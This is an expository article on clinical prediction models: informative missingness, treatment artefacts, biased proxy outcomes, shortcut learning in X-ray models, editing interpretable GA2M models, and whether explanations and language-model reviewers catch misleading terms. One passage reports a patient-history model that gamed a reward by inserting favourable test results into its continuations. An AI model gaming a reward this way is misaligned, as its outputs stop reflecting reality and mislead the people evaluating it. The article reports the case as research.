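The pneumonia project's data included blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. For most patients the recorded value is 0, because nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found that their 2015 model predicted a lower risk of death for these patients. They suggest that doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy. If so, the low risk at 0 reflects the doctors' impression of the patient, unlike the higher risk at levels above 50, which comes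 from the illness itself.

Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because all rates in that range had been coded as 0, for "normal". The researchers noticed this only because the model's curve for heart rate looked odd. They were unsure what risk the model should give for rates in that range, where it had no data. A hospital that entered a patient's actual heart rate of 80 would be using the model on a value absent from its training data.

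When the absence of a value says something about the outcome, statisticians call it **informative missingness**. Suppose that doctors decide whom to test by looking at the patient:

| How patients look | Patients | Deaths | Patients tested | Deaths among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 800 | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Ill | 200 | 50 | 180 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 260 | 47 |

Of the 260 patients with a test, 18.1% die, compared with 3.1% of the 740 without one. A model that used only whether a patient had the test, and not the result, would have an AUC of 0.72.

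### When doctors order a test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the fact that a test was ordered predicts survival. They studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked whether the records showed them alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they picked one order at random from every patient who had the test. All their models also included age, sex and race.

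Their first analysis did not use the test results and found that having a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were less likely to die. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

A white blood cell count, which can reveal an infection, can be misleading on its own. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. At 4 pm, survival was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign whatever the result. Repeating a test quickly is also a bad sign. Survival was 78.9% among patients who had a normal count less than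 a day after their previous test. When at least a year had passed between tests, survival was above 95% even for patients with abnormal counts.

The study's best-known result is that timing predicted survival better than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). That comparison included only patients who had the same test at least twice, so "timing" included the interval between the two. When the researchers used only one order per patient, the numerical result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests, and the hour of the day was the best for 104. Much of timing's advantage therefore seems to come from how soon a doctor wanted to repeat the test.

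Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with one test in each. The hour of the test would probably add less to the predictions of a model that also included diagnoses and drugs. Some of its predictive value may also be biological, because levels of certain substances in the blood rise and fall over the day. Whether a patient was a hospital inpatient explained part, but not all, of the link between the hour and survival.

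The number of hospital visits can also reflect clinicians' decisions. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. Its most predictive features were counts of recent visits. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Many patients who visited that often were on dialysis and came once or twice a week by appointment. If a hospital offered dialysis at home, similar patients would have far fewer visits.

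### Traces of treatment

Treatment can change what a measurement means. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 24,508 intensive care cases at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. A program used 17 variables to derive 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Fifteen clinicians then judged the risk for each rule's group of patients, without seeing how many had died.

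For one group with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the clinicians expected far more deaths than the data showed. The scale measures how well a patient responds, and the lowest score normally indicates deep unconsciousness. But the database also recorded the lowest score for intubated patients (those with a breathing tube), whose responsiveness nobody could assess. Among patients without a tube who scored below 8, 28% of 1,236 died, compared with 19% of 6,493 intubated patients.

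Pooling the two groups gives a death rate of about 20%, so a model given only the score would underestimate the danger to someone in a real coma. A sedated patient with a breathing tube may be less ill than the score implies, so the difference between the groups does not show that intubation protected anyone.

A second disagreement concerned the ratio of oxygen in a patient's arteries to oxygen in the air they breathe, which is low when the lungs are failing. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, who were all assigned the average value of 332.6. Staff had measured it mostly in seriously ill patients. About 60% of patients with a measurement were intubated, compared with about 6% of those without one. The model's data just above the average therefore came mainly from intubated patients. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6%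 of those who were not.

A random forest ranked this ratio as the most important variable for predicting death. The ratio also influenced the clinicians' answers more than anything else, but they used it to judge patients' lungs, whereas the algorithm used it as a proxy for intubation.

The original data had no column for intubation. Gennatas and colleagues added one from a later version of the database and found that the other variables predicted intubation with 97% accuracy. A model can therefore use information about a treatment even when the treatment is not one of its variables.

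### Spending as a measure of need

Decisions about care can also affect the outcome that a model predicts. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

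The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

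Costs depend on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients all reduce the care they get. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill they are. The pneumonia project had a similar problem when it used deaths in hospital as a proxy for deaths at home.

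To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the disparity, but a hospital could not achieve it just by retraining the model, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

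Training new models on different outcomes changed the makeup of the highest-risk group. Black patients made up 14.1% of the group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

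The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of health needs than spending, but it also depends on access to care, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the record. Everyone in this study had insurance, but Chen and colleagues report that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider with electronic records, so some of their illnesses may never enter a dataset.

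### Chest drains and hospital markings

X-rays can show what staff have done as well as what is wrong with the patient. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images:

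| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflects performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and would benefit most from a diagnosis.

Drains may also explain why some of these models perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found such a gap in a public X-ray collection where drains were more common in one sex. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that drains caused a large part of the gap.

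Researchers are still studying the problem in newer systems. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examine the role of drains in models that learn from images paired with text. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests a remedy on training data in which 75% of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung also show a drain. Few X-rays come with reliable labels for drains, so all three studies use a second neural network to find drains in some of the images. In the remedy study, that network had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers discarded images for which its predictions were uncertain.

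Other marks show where or how staff took the X-ray. Gennatas and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied partly on features identifying hospitals with many pneumonia cases and on signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine. Staff use portable machines for sicker patients.

In an extreme case during the COVID-19 pandemic, developers of early detectors often took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. A model could then get a perfect score by recognising the source, without using the lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset had 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 other images from a single American hospital. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from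 Spain.

The researchers checked whether the loss arose because published cases show unusually obvious disease. It remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They also found that the predictions depended partly on the letters marking a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between sources. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions also differed between sources.

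Using more similar sources did not solve the problem. Models trained on images from a single Spanish region also did well on held-out images but badly on the American set. Even a good score at a new hospital would not prove that a model had learned to recognise the disease, because neural networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and a model could use either one as a shortcut in both places. The networks also picked up real changes in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

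### Models of whole patient histories

The pneumonia models used a fixed table with one row per patient. Newer models use the whole sequence of a patient's tests, drugs and diagnoses, and learn to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. A longer history might show why a doctor chose a treatment, which would make it easier to separate the treatment's effect from the reason for giving it. But these models are still trained to predict what staff will do and record.

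Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, tested whether such a model had learned what drugs do. They trained it on 425,000 hospital admissions, then took the real histories of 500 patients for each comparison. At a point where a doctor might choose a treatment, they made two copies of the history, inserted a different drug into each, and had the model generate 200 possible continuations per copy. These are some of the results:

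| Drug and outcome | Change in the model's continuations | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and blood clotting | Slower clotting | The drug's real effect |
| Steroids and blood glucose | Higher glucose | The drug's real effect |
| Insulin and blood glucose | Higher glucose | Doctors give insulin to people with high glucose |
| Vasopressors and death | 6.9 percentage points more deaths | Doctors give these drugs to patients with dangerously low blood pressure |
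| Steroids in sepsis and death | 1.4 percentage points more deaths | Doctors give steroids to sicker patients |

Insulin lowers glucose, so the model has the direction of the effect backwards. Its predictions may still be accurate, because a patient who has just received insulin is likely to have a high glucose reading.

The researchers count six of the ten comparisons as correct, but only four of those match a drug's known biological effect. One of the other two links vasopressors to a higher risk of death. It counts as correct because patients who receive these drugs do die more often, but a doctor who took it as advice might withhold a drug the patient needs.

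In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the order of events in each patient's history. This halved the model's learned effect of steroids on glucose but left the false effect of insulin about the same. The model seems to have used the details of a patient's history for the steroid effect, but to have learned the insulin effect as a general association in the data.

Trying to correct the error through training made it worse. On a separate set of diabetes records, the researchers rewarded the model when its continuations showed drugs having the right effects. The model got the direction of the effect right in all three comparisons before this training and in none afterwards. It had learned to earn the reward by inserting favourable test results into the continuations, without representing how the drugs work.

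The model was also much worse at predicting the next event in records from other hospitals. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 6.3 on records from the original hospital and 776 on records from 208 others. Guessing at random among the model's 220 kinds of event would have scored 220. Much of the decline came from differences in how staff kept records. Diagnoses made up 18.1% of events in the other hospitals' data, compared with 1.5% in the original.

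About 30 minutes of further training on the new records reduced perplexity to 27.4. This large recovery shows only that the model had adapted to how those hospitals record care. The researchers did not repeat the drug comparisons on the new records.

FlatASCEND is small, with 14.5 million parameters, while some other models of patient records have more than a billion. A larger model might do better if its records included more of the reasons for treatment. Size alone would not be enough, because a model that predicts these records more accurately will also reproduce the link between insulin and high glucose more accurately.

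### Where these signals can be trusted

Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat the effects of hospital routines as noise. A doctor's decision to order a test at 4 am reflects experience and an examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. They suggest that insurers could use this information to forecast costs, and that when a database lacks test results, researchers could use the time between tests to guess which were abnormal. Both uses are predictive, so the predictor does not have to be a cause.

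In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the predicted death risks of 18.1% for tested patients and 3.1% for untested patients stay correct as long as the hospital chooses whom to test in the same way. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the same model would give every patient a risk of 18.1%, although only 7% die, and its AUC would fall from 0.72 to 0.5. The first hospital would have the same problem if it adopted routine testing. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on their data might work only at the two hospitals they studied, and they recommend that developers update such models as practice changes.

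The model fails more dangerously if doctors use it before deciding whom to test. No patient has been tested yet, so the model gives everyone a risk of 3.1%, including the 200 patients who look ill, a quarter of whom will die. If a doctor then decides not to order the test because the score is low, the patient's predicted risk will stay low.

Developers can also accidentally test a model with information that would not exist when the decision is made, because records from a completed hospital stay contain every test and treatment. A chest drain, for example, appears on an X-ray only after someone has found the collapsed lung.

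Even when the information is available in time, its value depends on who receives it. A night doctor who has never met the patient may benefit from a score that reflects a colleague's concern, but the colleague who ordered the tests learns much less from it. Hospital sepsis alerts have the same problem.

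## Finding and correcting misleading terms in a model

A risk score alone does not show a doctor whether it reflects the patient's illness or a colleague's decision to order a test. One remedy is to build the model from parts that people can read, then find and change the misleading ones. Caruana and colleagues proposed this in 2015, after finding the asthma pattern again in the old pneumonia records.

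### How a GA2M works

Their model belongs to a family known as generalized additive models, or GAMs. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, so every extra year of age adds the same amount to the log odds. A GAM replaces each of these products with a curve, which can be flat in one range and steep in another. A GA2M also has terms for selected pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

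Here β₀ is a baseline, the first sum adds up one curve per feature, and the second adds up one heat map per pair of features. The pneumonia model had a heat map for age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest predicted risk, while among the others predicted risk rose with age, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer cannot produce.

*InterpretML* (2019), which describes a widely used software package for these models, explains how a computer fits the curves. The computer goes through the features in turn, making a very small correction to one curve at a time, so the order of the features hardly matters. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues fitted the single-feature curves first, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could explain. They kept ten pairs, which made 56 terms in all. They repeated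 the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data and used the spread of the results to set each curve's error bars.

The pairs raised the GA2M's AUC only from 0.8542 to 0.8576. Most of its lead over logistic regression, which scored 0.8432, seems to come from the shape of the curves. The logistic regression used age bands and similar ranges that doctors had defined, and the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used them too.

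Each curve gives a patient a score in log odds. The scores on a curve average zero across the training patients, so a positive score means a higher risk than average. The age score was −0.27 below 50, reached zero at about 70 and was +0.35 at 86. If a patient's other scores add up to zero and the baseline risk is 10.0%, the predicted risk is 7.8% below age 50 and 13.6% at age 86.

### Editing the asthma term

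To edit a GA2M, a developer changes a score and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose the asthma score for people with asthma is −0.4. A baseline risk of 10.0% has log odds of −2.197, so the new total is −2.597, which converts back to a risk of 6.9%. These are the results of two possible edits:

| Asthma score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| −0.4 (as fitted) | 6.9% |
| 0 (term removed) | 10.0% |
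| +0.4 (term redrawn) | 14.2% |

The real term was smaller. The 20% reduction in odds that Lengerich and colleagues report for asthma corresponds to about −0.22.

Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the term or using human expertise to redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But doctors who are sure that asthma is dangerous may have little idea how large the score should be. Scores of +0.4 and +1.0 both raise the risk, and +1.0 gives a risk of 23.2%. A hospital that admits patients with a risk above 15% would send this patient home with a score of +0.4 and admit them with +1.0.

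A trial, or records that include similar patients whom doctors treated at home, would be a sounder source. The data on the 14,199 inpatients include neither. If a hospital had a good estimate of asthmatics' risk at home, it could model that risk directly, which Lasko and colleagues think the question required.

A single score for asthma also multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. A score of +0.4 raises a 2% risk to 3.0% and a 40% risk to 49.9%. But hospital care might help mildly and severely ill asthmatics in quite different proportions, which a single score cannot represent.

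The asthma term may not contain all of the misleading association between asthma and lower risk. Many people with asthma wheeze, and some also have a diagnosis of chronic lung disease. Both were features in the pneumonia model, and Lengerich and colleagues note that fitting the features in turn splits information between their curves. For example, if the baseline risk is 10.0% and the scores are −0.4 for asthma, −0.2 for chronic lung disease and −0.15 for wheezing, a patient with all three has a predicted risk of 5.0%. Removing the asthma term raises it to 7.3%, which is still below the baseline. An editor therefore needs to check the total predictions for patients with asthma as well as the asthma curve.

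### Other repairs

A neural network has no asthma term to edit. For such models, Caruana and colleagues list three other repairs, all of which require retraining: removing the asthma feature, leaving out the patients with asthma, or changing those patients' recorded outcomes to death.

An invented hospital shows how they differ. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have asthma. Wheezing affects 80 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900. Under current care, 6% of asthmatics and 11% of other patients die, whether or not they wheeze. A model that fits these records well would predict:

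| Repair | Wheezing patient with asthma | Wheezing patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 11% |
| Give asthmatics the same asthma score as others | 11% | 11% |
| Remove the feature and retrain | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Leave out asthmatics and retrain | 11% | 11% |
| Record all asthmatics as dead and retrain | 100% | 11% |

Removing the asthma feature does the most harm to patients who wheeze but don't have asthma. Nearly half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, so the retrained model treats wheezing as a sign of low risk and underestimates the risk for those without asthma. A reviewer looking for an asthma term would not find one. Caruana therefore advises developers to keep suspect features during training and edit their terms once they can see what the model has learned.

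Leaving asthmatics out of the model's training data gives them the same predicted risk as everyone else, but the data then contain no evidence about them. Recording them as dead would get every asthmatic admitted, but the model's output for them would no longer be a probability of death. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that this repair confuses care with death. If 20% of these asthmatics would die at home, none of the repairs would produce that figure.

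### Looking for suspect terms

An expert can check the graphs of 56 terms for misleading patterns in an afternoon, but Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission had 4,456 terms. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take about 74 hours. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, for example by how much the AUC falls when each one is removed. A term for a rare condition would rank near the bottom of that list even if its score were large, so they also suggest sorting by the largest score a term can give any patient.

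Another clue is a sudden change at a round number. Caruana's slides attribute such jumps almost always to human behaviour or policy, since illness seldom worsens abruptly at exactly 80 of anything. Lengerich and colleagues (2025) automated the search with two tests:

- **Jumps.** The program replaces a step in a curve with a straight slope and calculates how much worse the altered curve fits the patients' outcomes. If the fit is much worse, the step is probably real.
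- **Reversals.** The program looks for places where a rising curve starts to fall. It ignores valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle with danger on either side. A peak is more suspicious, since it means that the most abnormal patients do better than moderately abnormal ones.

In the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Risk fell when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, rose above 5, which indicates advanced kidney disease. In intensive care records from a Boston hospital, patients with blood sodium above 155 had a lower predicted risk than those at 145, although 155 is further from normal. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium.

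Resampling helps to show which of these features depend on only a few patients, although Lengerich and colleagues warn that some apparent jumps may still reflect sparse data. The tests also need a curve, and asthma is recorded only as yes or no, so its term cannot contain a jump or a peak. To find that term suspicious, a reviewer has to know whether asthma should raise or lower the predicted risk.

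Gennatas and colleagues collected clinicians' knowledge before showing them any results. They ranked their 126 rules for intensive care patients by the observed death rate, ranked them again by the clinicians' average estimate, and subtracted one rank from the other. The difference, which they call the delta rank, was −49 for the rule whose danger the clinicians most overestimated. They then investigated the rules with the largest differences and found the miscoded coma scores and the hidden influence of breathing tubes. Each clinician took about 41 minutes to assess all 126 rules.

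### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review far more curves than a clinician has time for. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted curves to text and gave them to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It also flagged the fall in risk at high creatinine levels in the pneumonia model and gave too few patients with such levels or more aggressive treatment as possible explanations. A clinician rated the response accurate and potentially useful.

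The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the curves or repeating information from its training data. When they reversed the effect of sex in a model of survival on the Titanic, GPT-4 wrote that men were more likely to survive and called the result counterintuitive.

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 miscalculated an 82-year-old pneumonia patient's risk of death as 57.2%. It converted the age score of 0.29 straight into a probability and left out the baseline. With the baseline, the risk is about 14%. The researchers describe the 57.2% answer as correct, so they missed the error too.

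Newer language models can examine a prediction model without seeing its terms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* reports a test in which Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. The flaw was a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a known risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in predicted risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It audited every model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals.

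The researchers wrote a program to find these three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. It found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real steps that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. Of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, 21 listed at least one problem. Someone would have to sort through these lists, though the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it.

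The researchers also asked for unexpected relationships that might be true of patients. Of the 601 that GPT-6 Astra listed for the unaltered models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Checking these relationships against later patients is a good way to remove chance patterns, but it would not have removed the asthma rule, because it did not arise by chance.

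### What reviewers miss

Readable models helped expose the asthma problem. But reviewers tend to investigate results that surprise them, so they can easily overlook a term that treatment has weakened but not reversed.

The pneumonia data contain a likely example. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues judged the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, to be consistent with medical knowledge because high levels raised the risk. Ten years later, Lengerich and colleagues, including Caruana, examined the curve for the same patients more closely. Risk rose steeply between levels of 30 and 40, then stayed flat until 80. They think the risk would keep rising smoothly without treatment, so the plateau suggests that doctors treated patients with higher levels differently.

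It is easy to invent a reason for a surprising curve. The 2015 model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care. For another jump at 86, they suggest that doctors may treat the very old differently, or that the jump may not be real. The curve is equally consistent with all of these explanations. Retraining the model with a related feature added or removed could also change the curve, so its exact shape is weak evidence for any of them.

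Experts can also remove accurate terms from a model. The clinicians in Gennatas and colleagues' study overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients whose other measurements were fairly good. They underestimated the danger of high urea nitrogen and of high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble. Changing the model to match their estimates would have made it worse on these points.

The same study tested the effect of deleting rules that clinicians dispute. Deletion lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the original data, but deleting the most disputed rules raised it on patients from later years. This suggests that some of those rules depended on how the hospital had recorded its data. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, however, lowered the AUC again. Disagreement with clinicians is therefore a good reason to investigate a rule before deciding whether to delete it.

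The data cannot always show whether a term is misleading. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell after age 100. In his slides, Caruana treats this drop as a fault to correct by forcing the curve to keep rising or stay level. The 2015 paper also describes the drop as probably false, because very few patients were over 95, but mentions that people who reach such an age may be unusually hardy. Correcting the curve is sensible, but it means relying on an assumption instead of weak evidence.

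### Explanations for opaque models

Many medical models, especially those for images, have no curves that people can read, so developers often add explanations after training, such as a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these explanations reveal when a model relies on something irrelevant. They trained some models on images with a planted signal, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and others on unaltered images.

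When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the same methods also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. All of them did poorly at revealing a model's reliance on a blurred background. Reviewers who don't suspect a tag may also never look at a heat map for an image that has one.

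The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The task was to assess models that identify dog breeds, so the participants needed no medical training. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warned about possible signals |
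|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about flawed models, but the typical participant who got no warning was only neutral about them. Only the group that received both a warning and scores for named concepts clearly rejected the flawed model. These scores measure how much a chosen concept, such as the tag, affects the prediction, so someone has to think of the concept first.

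*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may reveal unknown signals, and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation. This measure evaluates the explanations themselves, but a doctor might still overlook what they contain.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

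With a standard model and explanations, the clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without help. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explanations did not prevent this harm, and the clinicians did not reliably use them to recognise that the model was wrong.

More recent evidence is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

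Some studies do find a benefit, including *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but the researchers in that study only tested cases in which the model's advice was correct. Anything that persuades clinicians to agree with the model will raise their accuracy in those cases and lower it when the model is wrong. A study therefore needs both kinds of case to show whether explanations help clinicians distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

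### The case for readable models

Caruana responds to doubts about readable models by arguing that developers without them can't see what their models have learned. He says in his slides that every dataset has flaws and that models score better on accuracy tests when they learn those flaws. An opaque model trained on the pneumonia data would probably contain the same jumps and reversals, but nobody would see them. In the readable model, the strange heart-rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover how the database had coded normal values.

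For tables of patient data, a readable model may also be nearly as accurate as an opaque one. In the readmission study, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.7833, and the best opaque model had 0.7835. An opaque model is therefore hard to justify for this kind of data, even if reviewers catch only some of the faults in a readable one. The argument is weaker for X-rays, where no similarly simple set of curves is available.

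Readable curves are most useful when someone can investigate them using other records. In the most recent Boston intensive care data, risk peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and fell at higher levels. Lengerich and colleagues looked up the treatments and found that continuous dialysis use rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Dialysis is a plausible reason for the fall, and the researchers suggest that more patients with lower levels might benefit from it.

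## Testing and using prediction models in care

Testing a model on held-out patients may not expose a misleading term that reviewers overlooked or couldn't read. Those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data, so a model that rates asthmatics as being at lower risk will look correct on them too.

The mistake becomes visible only when doctors act on the model. In the earlier example of a hospital that gave most asthmatics intensive care, withholding that care from patients with a low predicted risk causes 72 extra deaths among 2,000 patients. The model still rates asthmatics as safer, although they now die more often than other patients, so its AUC falls from 0.51 to 0.31, which is worse than guessing. A hospital that monitored the AUC would notice the drop only after those deaths. Other models cause harm while their AUC stays the same or rises.

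### Self-fulfilling predictions

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of the earlier lung cancer example. In this version, doctors give palliative radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, so they withhold it from patients with fast-growing tumours, who would benefit most.

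Suppose 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, for which radiotherapy makes no difference to survival, and 1,000 have fast-growing ones:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths within six months | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

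The rule causes 200 extra deaths, and these deaths raise the AUC. Patients who were predicted to do badly now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen for a simple model with one yes-or-no predictor, which splits patients into two groups. They assume that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, that the new rule treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the rule treats the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall. The rule harms patients if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it, or gives treatment to a group that is hurt by it. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy before launch, so a model can meet them even after excellent results in external validation.

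In this setting, a change in the AUC can mean opposite things:

| Whom the new rule treats | Whom doctors treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

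Real hospitals usually treat some patients of each kind, so the table is only a rough guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it for judging models that hospitals already use without a proper evaluation. In their simulations, rules could cause harm while their AUC stayed stable or rose, even without unusually large treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

Checking calibration would help in the radiotherapy example, where the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. Researchers check calibration much less often than ranking, and it is easy to misread. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after launch, using it has not changed any patient's chances. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where it had no effect. Good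 calibration after launch is therefore no sign that a model has improved treatment, and poor calibration may mean that using the model has saved lives or that it has led to more deaths.

### When a useful model looks wrong

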